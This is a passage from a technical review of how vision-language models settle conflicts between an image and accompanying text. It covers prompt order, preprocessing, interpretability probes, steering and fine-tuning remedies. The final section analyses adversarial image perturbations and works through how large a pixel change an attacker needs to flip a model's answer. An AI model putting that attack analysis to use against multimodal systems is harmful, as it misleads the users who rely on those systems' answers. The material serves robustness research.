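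Li and colleagues first reproduced the effect with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,000 photograph questions. With the original prompt, placing the image last cut the model's accuracy from 42.6% to 28.9%. They then removed the warning, put an instruction to answer from the image before both inputs and put the question after both, so that the two conditions differed only in the order of the image and the passage. On 807 questions that the model could answer from either input alone, placing the image after the passage raised the share of answers matching the image from 14.9% to 32.6%.

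This second prompt differs from the first in several ways, so to isolate the placement of the instructions, Li and colleagues kept the original wording and warning but always put them before both inputs. The effect of moving the image last went from −28.6 points to +9.5. This is the most direct evidence for their explanation, but it comes from an exploratory check on about 20 examples, and they didn't run it on Phi-3.5.

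In the main experiment, three open models answered questions about 240 photographs from each of two collections, with the instructions fixed. Putting the image last raised the share of answers that followed the image by 12 to 28 percentage points in all six combinations of model and collection. On one collection, Idefics3-8B's share rose from 41.0% to 67.7%, so it went from mostly following the text to mostly following the image. Three speech models also followed a recording more often when it came after the text.

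For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the swap moved the average log-odds towards the image by 0.65 on one collection and 1.07 on the other. A shift of 1 would lower a 60% probability of the text's answer to about 36%.

Li and colleagues also replaced the image with a correct typed description and swapped the order of the correct and false descriptions. The later description gained as much as 55.6 points in some cases and lost 11.4 in others. A general tendency to follow the last input could therefore contribute to the image result, but it seems too inconsistent to explain that result fully.

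When the passage was unrelated to the question, the order changed the share of image answers by less than 3 points. This fits better with order changing the weights in the additive rule than with order adding a fixed bonus to the last input. For Idefics3 on the first collection, the bonus would be about 3.8 in log-odds, enough to multiply the odds of the image's answer by 46. Putting the image last should then have corrected some of the 12% of questions that the model got wrong with the image first, but accuracy fell by about 2 points. Extra weight on the image evidence wouldn't correct those errors, because that evidence already favours the wrong answer.

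### Relevant text and instructions

Deng and colleagues found that models follow text more when it is relevant to the question, but most of the effect seems to depend on whether the text answers the question. Molmo-7B-D followed random Wikipedia passages 9.4% of the time and passages chosen by keyword search only slightly more often, but it followed false descriptions 59.4% of the time.

Telling a model which input to use has a limited effect. It changed Qwen2-VL-7B's text preference ratio only slightly. When Deng and colleagues gave models a false passage, adding an instruction to focus on the image raised accuracy from 28.7% to 34.3% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 50.8% to 54.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Each gain was only about a ninth of the accuracy lost to the false passage.

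Li and colleagues' prompt already told the models to answer from the image. Even so, when the image came first, Pixtral-12B gave the image's answer on only 23.5% of the items in one collection, although it was right 91.5% of the time with the image alone. With an added sentence telling models to prioritise the image in a conflict, the order effect was 89% to 145% of its original size. An instruction can change how often a model uses the image, but the layout still affects the choice.

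### How preprocessing changes the evidence

Software resizes an image and sometimes cuts it into pieces before the vision encoder processes it. Qwen2.5-VL resizes each image to keep its total number of pixels within set limits. LLaVA-v1.6 fits the image onto one of a few fixed canvases, cuts the canvas into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels, and adds a small overview of the whole image.

Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B images prepared in the LLaVA style, without changing its weights or the wording of the prompt. For each picture of a passage, they chose the canvas that kept the most of the image, padded the leftover space and cut the canvas into tiles. They also made an overview by resizing the picture and cropping its centre to 336 by 336 pixels. The language model received 144 vectors for each tile and each overview.

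On the single-passage test with NQ-SWAP, Qwen's gap fell from +9.7 to −37.2, which is close to the −34.9 of LLaVA-v1.6-7B. Preprocessing alone was therefore enough to turn a model that slightly favoured pictures into one that strongly favoured typed text. (Lee and colleagues' main results give Qwen's starting gap as +3.8, but the difference is small next to a drop of 47 points.)

The reverse experiment moved LLaVA only from −34.9 to −30.9, but it swapped only part of the preprocessing. Lee and colleagues resized the images by Qwen's rule, then passed them through LLaVA's usual preprocessing, which still cut them into tiles. The small change therefore doesn't show that LLaVA's preference for typed text comes from its weights.

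Qwen's gap may also have dropped without any change in how much it relies on images. Qwen may have read the pictures less well, because tile borders can cut through lines of text and the centre crop can remove the edges of a passage. The transcription check doesn't rule this out, because it covered only the normal preprocessing. In the additive rule's terms, the image evidence may have become weaker while the image weight stayed the same.

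The passage's appearance can also change the result without making the passage harder to read. When Lee and colleagues printed whole passages in red or on a yellow background, the gap changed only a little. It changed much more when they coloured only the words that contained the answer. They treat this as an upper bound, since whoever highlights the answer must already know it. They left the typed passage plain, so the test doesn't show whether emphasis in typed text, such as capital letters, would work as well.

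### Four attempts to fix the order effect

Lee and colleagues tried to make models less sensitive to format and order, mostly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ConflictQA. The table gives the gap before and after each remedy. The last column shows how far apart the gaps are for the two orders. Zero would mean that order had no effect on the average.

| Remedy | Picture first | Typed text first | Distance between orders |
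|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to consider both inputs | −69.0 to −17.5 | +73.8 to +45.7 | 143 to 63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −69.0 to −67.1 | +73.8 to +52.0 | 143 to 119 |
| Direct preference optimisation | −68.9 to −88.1 | +68.5 to +65.6 | 137 to 154 |
| Steering, strongest setting | −38.6 to −87.0 | +77.8 to +60.0 | 116 to 147 |

Lee and colleagues consider fine-tuning the most effective remedy, but on these figures the instruction did better at reducing the order effect. It reduced the effect in both models, and cut the difference between GPT-5.4's two gaps from 62 points to 9. Lee and colleagues reject the instruction because it increased GPT-5.4's lean towards pictures, to +71.3 with the picture first and +80.5 with the typed text first.

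Lee and colleagues used 2,620 examples for the supervised fine-tuning. Most showed a false passage as a picture and had the original correct answer as the target. In the single-passage test, the fine-tuned model followed false passages shown as pictures less often (83.3% of the time, down from 92.9%) and true ones slightly more often (83.9%, up from 80.4%), so it learned more than a general distrust of pictures.

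Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Here the rejected answer was always the one in the picture. Steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it writes, and Lee and colleagues chose vectors that push the model to follow the text. Both methods push the model towards the text in either order, which weakens its preference for the picture when the picture comes last but strengthens its preference for the text when the text comes last. Neither method could therefore be expected to remove the order effect.

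Qwen's results rest on only 135 pairs of passages, each used twice, and its steering results rest on fewer. A gap of zero is also a doubtful goal, because both passages in the two-passage tests are false, and a model that follows each half the time is still wrong. It would be better to follow neither. Fine-tuning helped with this, cutting the share of items on which Qwen followed the false picture from 43.8% to 33.5%.

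### Is the preference an artefact of the test?

The claim fits the Qwen and InternVL models well, but not all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the picture in all six of its results (three tests on two datasets), and both LLaVA models favoured the typed text in all six of theirs. The LLaVA models' preference for text also appeared in other setups. The LLaVA family followed false passages most often in Deng and colleagues' tests on photographs, and the two LLaVA models that Basavaraj and Chandel tested gave text evidence more weight than image evidence.

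Barua and colleagues used a single prompt template with the image always first, so the stable weights they report are compatible with the order effect. Weights that stay stable under blur and garbled words may still change in a different layout.

The fixed order may also have affected the size of the weights. Li and colleagues found that the later input had the advantage, and Barua and colleagues always put the passage after the image. Two of their models still weighted image evidence more heavily, and that preference might be stronger with the image last. Their finding that Qwen2.5-VL-3B weights text more heavily on photographs is less secure, because Li and colleagues found an order effect in the same model.

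The kind of image also affects the preference. When the image is a picture of a passage of text, the two inputs probably provide nearly equal evidence, so a small change in the weights can decide the answer.

Counting answers makes such a change look larger. If the text's answer is ahead by 0.2 in log-odds on every item, a model that always gives the more probable of the two answers will have a gap of −100. A shift of 0.4 towards the image would take it to +100. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's swing from −69 to +74 could therefore come from a modest shift in log-odds. Lee and colleagues report only counts, so the size of the shift is unknown.

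Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, give a different reason to doubt that one number can describe a model's preference. They damaged either the image or the text in four steps and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the undamaged input. In one test, the image and text contained different arithmetic problems, and five of the six open models moved further when the text was damaged. In the other, a chart and a written report supported different answers to the same question, and all six models moved further when the chart was damaged.

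The chart result stayed the same when the researchers replaced each chart with a picture of a plain table, so it doesn't depend on reading bars and axes. The two tests also differ because the model chooses which question to answer in the arithmetic problems, but chooses between two answers to the same question with the charts.

Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for how much each kind of damage lowered accuracy when a model had only one input. But an input can lose much of its evidence before accuracy falls, so the adjustment doesn't show whether the weights or the evidence differed between the tests. Some of the models that Barua and colleagues tested also weighted the inputs differently depending on the kind of question.

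A direct test would be to fit the additive rule twice on the same items, once with the image first and once with it last. If the rule predicted the answers well both times but with different weights, the integration bias would depend on the prompt layout as well as the model. A value measured in one layout could then be misleading for a system that uses another, such as one that adds retrieved documents after the user's photograph.

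## Where in the network the choice is made and how training shapes it

Reordering the prompt can reverse a model's preference without changing its parameters, so the model must settle the conflict as it processes each prompt. The additive rule predicts the model's choice but doesn't show where in the network the model makes it. To find out, researchers read the network's internal values while it answers, or alter those values and check whether the answer changes.

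Each layer of the language model updates one vector per token, called the token's hidden state. Attention heads, usually a few dozen per layer, move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A small network called an MLP then transforms each hidden state separately. The model computes its first answer word from the hidden state of the prompt's last token, so information from the image or the passage must reach that token to affect the choice.

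### Two models that commit at different depths

The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to the hidden state of an intermediate layer, which gives the word the model would choose if it stopped there. Activation patching tests whether a component affects the answer. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy the component's output from one run into the other, and record how much the answer changes.

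*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* (ICML 2026) applies the logit lens and patching to CLEVR-CONFLICT, a controlled set of image-text conflicts with verified answers. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image on 9.2% of the conflicts and Qwen2.5-VL on 80.7%. Under the logit lens, LLaVA's answer stabilized in the middle layers, while Qwen's switched sharply in the late ones. Patching identified the bridge module, which connects the vision encoder to the language model, as the causal entry point for image information.

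The finding about the bridge module follows almost directly from the architecture. In models of this design, all information about the image reaches the language model through this module, so changing the module's output is bound to affect the response. The finding shows where the image enters the language model, but the model may weigh it against the text much later in the network.

Replacing MLP outputs in the layers where each model commits tests the choice more directly. It flipped 73.3% of the items on which Qwen had followed the text, but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. The study attributes the gap to the decision being concentrated in Qwen and distributed in LLaVA. However, the two percentages are calculated from very different shares of the items. If every answer followed either the image or the text, Qwen followed the text on about 19% of all items and LLaVA on about 91%, so the replacement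 changed roughly 14% of all Qwen's answers and 21% of LLaVA's.

The study also found that a conflicting text must activate the answer favoured by the model's language prior before the MLPs amplify it, so the MLPs don't favour text by themselves.

The contrast between the two models may not hold on other data. *Beyond Modality Preference* tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMCD, a set of 5,600 conflicts about coloured shapes from *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues, 2025). The model followed the image on 6.9% of them. Asking it to think step by step raised this to 79.1%, but the same request lowered the newer Qwen3-VL-8B's rate from 93.1% to 37.9%. Qwen2.5-VL's late switch towards the image may therefore be specific to one kind of item and prompt rather than a fixed trait.

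### Both answers are present in the hidden states

A model might follow the text because its hidden states don't encode what the image shows. Probing tests this by training a simple classifier to predict the image's content from the hidden states alone. If the classifier succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, whether or not the model uses it.

Hua and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal activations of four models as they processed conflicting image-caption pairs made from the everyday photographs in Pascal VOC. After the early layers, the classifiers recovered both the picture's label and the caption's label very accurately, whichever input the question asked about. Another classifier, trained to tell matching pairs from conflicting ones, reached nearly 100% accuracy in the final layers. It peaked later than the label classifiers, which suggests that the models encode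 each input first and the conflict afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues could also decode the conflict from the intermediate layers of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and found that the attention patterns for detecting and resolving a conflict diverge at different stages of the network.

To measure which label stands out more, Hua and colleagues then clustered the hidden states without using labels and checked whether the clusters matched the picture labels or the caption labels better. On Pascal VOC, Qwen2.5-VL's clusters matched whichever input the question named. On CIFAR-100, a collection of very small pictures, they matched the captions even when the question was about the picture, and the model named the picture correctly only 31.4% of the time. Across all models and datasets, the difference between how well the last layer's clusters matched the two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy.

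This correlation is probably less informative than it looks. The model picks its next word from the last layer's hidden state. If it is about to answer with the caption's label, items with the same caption label will lie close together in that state, so the clusters may just reflect the answer.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten models on altered pictures, such as a blue banana, that conflict with what the model learned in training rather than with any text. For each item, they measured the distance between the model's hidden states for the altered and normal versions. The distance was about as large when the model wrongly answered "yellow" as when it correctly answered "blue", with a ratio between 0.81 and 1.20 in every model. Classifiers could identify the colour from the hidden states by a tenth of the way through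 each network, equally well for right and wrong answers.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode the colour but fail to use it, which they call an arbitration failure. This matches Li and colleagues' finding that they could redraw five-legged animals from the image vectors of models that miscounted the legs. Under the additive rule, the information is in the network but has too little effect on the answer.

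Their evidence about where arbitration fails is weaker. Across seven models, accuracy correlated at 0.85 with how far the image's answer outscored the remembered one in the final layer. But the model answers with the word that scores highest in that layer, so that lead is nearly the same thing as accuracy.

They also copied the hidden states of all tokens from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one, at a layer they had chosen with the logit lens. Between 60% and 84% of the answers changed from the image's colour to the usual one. Copying only the last token's hidden state changed at most 1%. They read this as proof that the layer affects the choice between image and memory. But the copied image vectors came from a picture of a yellow banana, so a model that reported the image perfectly would also have switched to "yellow". The experiment shows that the image tokens still carried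 the colour at that depth, but not that memory overrides the image there.

### Attention heads that change the answer

To look for the parts of the network that choose between the two labels, Hua and colleagues multiplied the outputs of individual attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL by factors from −10 to 10. They found three kinds of head. Router heads promote the answer from whichever input the question refers to, image heads always promote the picture's answer, and caption heads always promote the caption's. The table shows the model's accuracy after they amplified one head of each kind tenfold. They identified all three on Pascal VOC.

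| Question about | Dataset | Unaltered | Router head | Image head | Caption head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Pascal VOC | 91.7% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 73.5% |
| Picture | CIFAR-10 | 34.5% | 44.5% | 47.5% | 24.8% |
| Picture | CUB-Color (birds) | 59.4% | 60.8% | 63.1% | 40.3% |
| Caption | Pascal VOC | 86.0% | 92.3% | 55.0% | 96.3% |
| Caption | CIFAR-10 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 90.5% | 99.3% |
| Caption | CUB-Color (birds) | 78.1% | 73.2% | 43.5% | 95.6% |

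The image head gained up to 13 points on questions about the picture and lost up to 35 on questions about the caption. The router head mostly avoided this trade-off, but its gains were small where the model already did well, and it made caption answers worse on the bird photographs. None of the three heads controls the preference alone. With the image head amplified tenfold, the model still misidentified the CIFAR-10 picture more than half the time.

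Other researchers have found similar heads with different methods. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) runs a model on the same image twice, once with a true premise in the text and once with a false one. It then copies each head's output from the true-premise run into the false-premise run. If this makes the model less likely to accept the false premise, the head was driving the error, and if it makes the model more likely to accept it, the head was counteracting the error. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) uses the logit lens to separate heads that favour remembered facts from heads that favour the image.

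*Beyond Modality Preference* searches for attention heads that can shift the model towards either the image's answer or the text's. It measures the margin, which is the log-odds with the sign reversed, so a positive value favours the image's answer. The model processes each conflict item with both inputs, with the image alone and with the text alone. The researchers copy a head's output from the image-only run into the conflict run and measure how much the margin rises, then copy its output from the text-only run and measure how much the margin falls. The head's score on each item is the smaller of the two effects, with negative effects counted as zero, and these scores are averaged over items. For example, a head that raises the margin by 1.5 from the image-only run and lowers it by 0.4 from the text-only run scores 0.4 on that item. The researchers call the 30 highest-scoring heads, out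 of more than 1,000, arbitration heads.

Ten items were enough to find these heads, and the same heads worked on other benchmarks. Their name may overstate their role, though, because a head that only relays an answer chosen elsewhere would also score highly. Its output would contain the image's answer in the image-only run and the text's answer in the text-only run.

### Attention shares

Another common explanation is that models follow text because they pay more attention to it. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, measure this with a Modality Dominance Index (MDI):

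MDI = (A_T / N_T) / (A_O / N_O)

The index is the average attention per text token while the model writes its answer (A_T/N_T), divided by the same average for image or other non-text tokens (A_O/N_O). A_T and A_O are the total attention each group receives, and N_T and N_O are the numbers of tokens. An index above 1 means that the average text token gets more attention than the average image token. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions about images, the index rose from 2.3 in the first two layers to 33.1 in the last two.

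The image tokens together received 54.4% of the attention in those last layers, so an index of 33 doesn't mean the model almost ignores the image. The index is high because it compares the average text token with the average image token, and there are so many image tokens. If 3,000 image tokens shared 54.4% of the attention and 100 text tokens shared the rest, the average text token would get about 25 times as much as the average image token.

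The index can also change when the information in the input stays the same. Wu and colleagues repeated the sound tokens given to an audio model ten times, and its late-layer index rose from 1.2 to 8.7. They conclude that redundant tokens dilute attention and so contribute to text dominance. They also removed 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens with a method designed to keep the informative ones. The index fell from 15.6 to 3.5, but accuracy barely changed, from 33.2% to 33.7%. If the index measured how much the model relies on images, such a large fall should have affected the answers more.

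Wu and colleagues also sorted LLaVA-1.5-7B's questions into five groups by their index. Adding the image raised the model's accuracy from 10% to 30% in the group with the highest index and lowered it from 20% to 15% in the group with the lowest. They take this to mean that the model neglects images most on the questions where it needs them most. But the 20-point gain means the image helped the model a lot on those questions, even though the model gave each image token little attention.

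Wu and colleagues call the index a diagnostic statistic, not a causal measure of a modality's importance. It is also a poor way to compare modality preference across models. In the last layers it is twice as high for Qwen2.5-VL-7B as for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but on CLEVR-CONFLICT Qwen2.5-VL followed the image far more often than the later LLaVA-v1.6.

A large share of attention on text doesn't mean that the model is reading the text closely. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Penalization of Language Priors* (2024) reports that text received over 90% of the attention in its tests, and that the pattern stayed similar when the researchers replaced the image with noise or left it out. Most of the attention went to special tokens that carry little information, not to the question.

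The choice depends more on which heads attend to the image than on the total attention the image gets. *Beyond Modality Preference* increased attention to the image in 30 random heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, and the share of answers that followed the image on one benchmark stayed at about 47%. Doing the same in the 30 arbitration heads raised the share to 80%.

### Training data as an explanation

Most accounts of text-following start from the fact that the language model learns from text first. It trains on trillions of tokens of text, then on much less image-text data. For example, one method that retrains a model from the language-model stage uses 558,000 examples to connect the image encoder and 665,000 to teach the model to follow instructions. Deng and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that "blind faith in text" may come from this imbalance between text-only and paired data.

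The argument assumes that the skills a model learns from text alone carry over to passages that accompany an image. It also assumes that the paired training is too short, or too easy to solve from text, to correct the habit. Finally, it assumes that the text in the paired training is rarely false, because otherwise the model would learn to check it against the image. These assumptions are plausible for many models, but developers seldom publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check them.

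*Looking Beyond Text* (2024) reports that Chameleon, which was pretrained on balanced amounts of text and image tokens, showed much less language bias than the other models. This gives some support to the idea that the training mix affects the bias, but Chameleon is only one model and also differs from the others in architecture.

The imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because models with opposite preferences share it. Hua and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision and InstructBLIP consistently favoured the image, although both contain language models that learned from text first. Two of the four models that Barua and colleagues tested also gave more weight to image evidence than to text evidence.

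Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, which both use a Qwen2 language model. When the colour in the image contradicted the model's memory, the image's answer scored higher than the remembered one in the final layer on 96% of items for LLaVA-OneVision and 75% for Qwen2-VL. The two models' text-only training was presumably very similar, so the difference probably comes from the vision encoder or from the training on paired images and text.

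### Mismatched attention keys

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MaLoRA*, propose a mechanism that could connect training history to text-following. For each token, an attention head computes a query, which represents what the token is looking for, and compares it with a key from every earlier token:

score = (query · key) / √d

d is the length of the two vectors. The head turns the scores into shares of attention, giving more to keys that match the query well. Zheng and colleagues argue that because text-only training has shaped the queries, they match the keys of text tokens better than those of image tokens.

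To test this, they measured the distance between the two sets of keys with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. In the first layer of three models, the value was between 0.57 and 0.95 between image keys and text keys but at most 0.09 between keys of the same kind, which shows that image keys and text keys form separate groups.

But this separation alone doesn't show that the model will follow the text. The score depends on how well a query matches a key, and two separate groups of keys could match a query equally well. Qwen2.5-VL's keys are also separated, yet the model often follows the image. The measurements are also inconsistent about which model has the larger gap. In the first layer, it was larger for LLaVA-1.5-7B than for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the order was reversed in another early-layer measurement in the same paper.

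Zheng and colleagues then tried to close the gap with fine-tuning. Their method, MaLoRA, builds on LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. MaLoRA uses separate additions for image keys and text keys, a gate that selects which to apply to each token, and a penalty on the distance between the two groups. It reduced the discrepancy by 0.03 to 0.18 and increased attention from text to image tokens in most layers. It also matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on 14 benchmarks with all three models. The largest gain was on DynaMath, a test of visual mathematics, where Qwen3-VL-8B scored 41.4%, compared with 36.2% after ordinary LoRA.

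These gains only partly support the mismatched-keys explanation. On another mathematics benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 0.06 points when Zheng and colleagues trained it with the distance penalty alone and 1.78 points when they trained only the gate to recognise token types. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two gains were nearly equal. Also, nearly all the tests were ordinary benchmarks without misleading text, so they don't show how much the model's preference changed. MaLoRA made short answers about 31% slower to produce, though the relative slowdown should be smaller for longer ones.

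### Changing the preference by training

A more direct remedy is to train on conflicts. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions with added text, some of it altered, which reduced the text bias. Lee and colleagues trained on false passages shown as pictures, which removed only part of the order effect. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on its own set of conflicts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, reduced errors the most, while supervised fine-tuning on correct answers gave promising and stable results.

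What a model learns from such training depends on the mix of examples. If the accompanying text is always false, the easiest thing to learn is to ignore text, and the model would then no longer benefit from accurate passages. Relying more on images could also make adversarial images more harmful.

### Changing the preference while the model runs

Lee and colleagues also tried steering, or adding a vector to the hidden states, as one remedy for the order effect. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used the difference between hidden states for altered and ordinary pictures as the vector. Adding it at the best layer of each of three models raised accuracy on altered colours by 1.4 to 3.4 points. A more selective version that acts on individual learned features raised it by 2.0 to 3.8 points. In most cases, both versions also made a few correct answers wrong. For InternVL2, the selective version corrected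 14 of 293 items and made 3 correct ones wrong.

Steering worked best at early layers. For InternVL2, steering at the layer where the logit lens shows the image's answer taking the lead gained at most 0.3 points, whereas steering at the third layer gained up to 3.8. Steering at the layer where a preference becomes visible may therefore be too late to change it.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues steer between image and accompanying text. They give a model the same conflict with an instruction to follow the image and with an instruction to follow the text, and use the average difference between the hidden states as the steering vector. *Beyond Modality Preference* tested this method again and compared it with steering the arbitration heads. It changes the attention scores in those heads by

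new score = old score ± α × c

where c, between 0 and 1, is the head's influence relative to the strongest head, and α is 30. The sign is positive for tokens of the trusted input and negative for those of the other input.

The table shows results on a benchmark of 2,000 conflicts about photographs, when the goal was to follow the image. Each pair gives the percentage of replies that matched the image's answer, then the percentage that matched the text's.

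| Model | Image alone (correct) | No change | Instruction to use the image | Steering vector | Arbitration heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85 | 47 / 42 | 61 / 28 | 60 / 28 | 80 / 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84 | 33 / 55 | 49 / 40 | 52 / 11 | 60 / 16 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 87 | 33 / 55 | 39 / 50 | 44 / 25 | 61 / 26 |
| InternVL3-8B | 83 | 30 / 57 | 42 / 46 | 30 / 15 | 52 / 24 |

Steering the arbitration heads had the largest effect on image answers in every model. Steering them toward the text also worked, and 81% to 87% of replies then matched the text's answer.

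The steering vector cut InternVL3-8B's text answers from 57% to 15% without adding any image answers, so more than half of the replies matched neither the image nor the text. These figures come from the developers of the competing method, who used the standard vector strength for this model and note that the result is sensitive to it. Steering the arbitration heads caused a smaller increase in replies that matched neither, from about 12% to 24% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

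An α of 30 is also a very strong intervention. Attention shares depend exponentially on the scores, so the change multiplies the ratio of attention on a trusted token to attention on a competing one by exp(60 × c), which is about 400 even for a head with c = 0.1. The strongest heads nearly stop attending to the competing input, so the method is closer to hiding part of the prompt than to adjusting the balance between inputs. Applying the same change to all the heads worked almost as well on Qwen3-VL-8B, with 77% image answers.

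Removing the text would therefore be a simpler way to make a model follow the image, and the table suggests it would also be more accurate, since all four models did better with the image alone. *Beyond Modality Preference* acknowledges that using only the trusted input is a strong alternative when someone has already decided which input to trust. It argues for steering because the image and text usually agree, and a model given both then does better than with either alone. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 94.5% of questions correctly from an image and a matching text, compared with 85.4% from the image alone.

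An adaptive version therefore steers strongly when the inputs seem to conflict and only a little otherwise. To detect conflicts, it runs the model on each input alone and measures how much the scores given to the most likely next words differ. On 200 matching and 200 conflicting pairs, a threshold on this difference correctly identified 83% of the conflicts and 74% of the matching pairs. The two extra runs add computation to each answer. The method also can't determine which input is right, so someone has to choose the trusted one in advance.

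## What a preference should predict about adversarial images

The additive rule only partly supports the intuition that text-following models are safer when an attacker can alter a photograph but not the truthful passage beside it. Under the rule, the harm depends on how much weight the model gives the image, which a preference partly measures. It also depends on how far a small change to the pixels can shift the image evidence, which a conflict test doesn't measure.

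### The additive rule under attack

In this situation the text's answer is the true one, so positive log-odds mean that the model is right. The unaltered photograph also supports the truth, so the image evidence starts out positive, and the attacker tries to make it negative. The rule itself is the same as before:

joint log-odds = text weight × text evidence + image weight × image evidence + prior

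The attacker controls only the image. If the weights stay fixed, so do the text's contribution and the prior, and the model switches to the attacker's answer once

opposing image evidence > (text weight × text evidence + prior) / image weight

Opposing image evidence is how strongly the altered image favours the attacker's answer. With a prior of zero, the right-hand side is the integration bias times the text evidence, so a model with an integration bias of 2 would withstand any image whose evidence is less than twice as strong as the passage's.

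Using the rule this way is an inference, because Barua and colleagues fitted it only to inputs that they had weakened, but their numbers give a sense of scale. With their fitted weights and average evidence for photographs, the threshold is about 7.0 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 3.3 for Qwen3.5-4B. Ordinary clear photographs supplied image evidence of about 3.4 and 3.0, respectively. To overturn the model's answer on an average item, an attacker would need an image that supplies about twice as much evidence as an ordinary photograph for the first model, but only about a tenth more for the second.

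### From image evidence to pixels

These thresholds don't show how much an attacker has to change the pixels. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* makes that connection for a simpler kind of model, a classifier with two inputs such as video and sound. A separate encoder turns each input into a vector, and a single linear layer scores every class from the two vectors together. Because that layer is linear, the correct class's lead over its closest rival splits into a sum:

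lead = weight₁ × margin₁ + weight₂ × margin₂ + constant

Each margin measures how far one input's vector lies on the correct side of the boundary between the two classes. Each margin's weight is how much the lead changes when that margin changes by one unit. The constant is the same for every input.

The proof also needs a limit on how fast a perturbation can change a margin. Call this limit the sensitivity: a perturbation of size d to the first input changes margin₁ by at most sensitivity₁ × d. If the attacker leaves the second input alone, margin₂ doesn't move, and the lead can fall by at most weight₁ × sensitivity₁ × d. The classifier makes a mistake only when the lead reaches zero, so

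smallest perturbation that flips the answer ≥ lead / (weight₁ × sensitivity₁)

The lead is the same whether the attacker changes the image or the text, so the bounds for the two inputs can differ only through the product of weight and sensitivity.

The proof measures a perturbation's size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, whereas the budgets used so far cap the largest change to any pixel. For an attack on one input, the reasoning holds under either measure, as long as the sensitivity and the budget use the same one.

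A preference for one input raises that input's weight and, according to the same analysis, also affects the other input's margin. When one input is reliable enough on its own, the classifier learns less from the other, whose margin stays small and adds little to the lead.

The experiments fit this account, but they don't isolate the effect of the preference. One classifier had to recognise 31 human actions, such as playing an instrument, from video frames and sound, and it relied mostly on the sound. Its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 61.6% after an attack on the frames, but to 11.0% after an attack of the same size on the sound. The study also found that the classifier was much more sensitive to changes in the sound. Both the reliance on sound and this sensitivity made the attack more effective, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

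The bound is proven for jointly trained classifiers with a linear output layer, but not for vision-language models, where image and text vectors interact in every layer. A model with a bound of 4/255 is safe against perturbations up to that size and may well withstand larger ones, so comparing two models' bounds doesn't prove which would fail at a smaller perturbation.

### Two models that both follow the text

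The additive rule has the same form as the bound, with the joint log-odds in place of the lead and the image evidence in place of the margin. Combining the two is a second inference.

Suppose two models, P and Q, both have a prior of 0 and an image weight of 1. The text weight is 1.45 for P and 0.60 for Q. For both models, a passage gives text evidence of 6 and a clear photograph gives image evidence of 3. These values are realistic. P's integration bias matches that of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on photographs, Q's is typical of Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, and the evidence is close to Qwen3.5-4B's averages on photographs. Barua and colleagues fitted image weights below 1, but with a prior of 0, only the ratio of the two weights affects which answer wins.

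Suppose also that each 1/255 of perturbation lets an attacker move the image evidence by 2 units in P and 0.5 units in Q. These sensitivities are invented because there appear to be no published measurements of image evidence per unit of perturbation.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Text contribution | 1.45 × 6 = 8.7 | 0.60 × 6 = 3.6 |
| Image contribution, clear photograph | 3 | 3 |
| Log-odds for the text's answer in an ordinary conflict | 8.7 − 3 = +5.7 | 3.6 − 3 = +0.6 |
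| Opposing image evidence needed to overturn the text | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| Change needed if the photograph first agrees with the text | 3 + 8.7 = 11.7 | 3 + 3.6 = 6.6 |
| Image evidence moved per 1/255 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Perturbation that flips the answer | 5.85/255 | 13.2/255 |

Both models follow the text in an ordinary conflict, and P follows it much more firmly. An adversarial image needs more than twice as much opposing evidence to overturn P's answer as to overturn the other model's. But P's answer flips first, at a perturbation of 5.85/255, because the attacker can move P's image evidence four times as fast.

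P's heavier weight on text does help it. If Q were as sensitive as P, Q would give the wrong answer at 3.3/255. P withstands larger perturbations than Q as long as its sensitivity is less than about 1.8 times Q's (11.7 / 6.6). This factor is smaller than the 2.4 ratio of their integration biases because the photograph's support for the correct answer protects both models by the same amount.

The comparison also depends on the budget. At 4/255 both models answer correctly, and at 16/255 both are wrong. At 8/255, P gives the true answer a probability of about 1%, while Q gives it about 93%. A study that tested only 4/255 or only 16/255 would find no difference in which answer the two models prefer.

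### What a following rate hides

If the prior is zero and the image evidence moves at a constant rate, the calculation for P and Q reduces to one line:

perturbation that flips the answer = (integration bias × text evidence + clean image evidence) / sensitivity

The corresponding condition for following the text in an ordinary conflict is

integration bias × text evidence > clean image evidence

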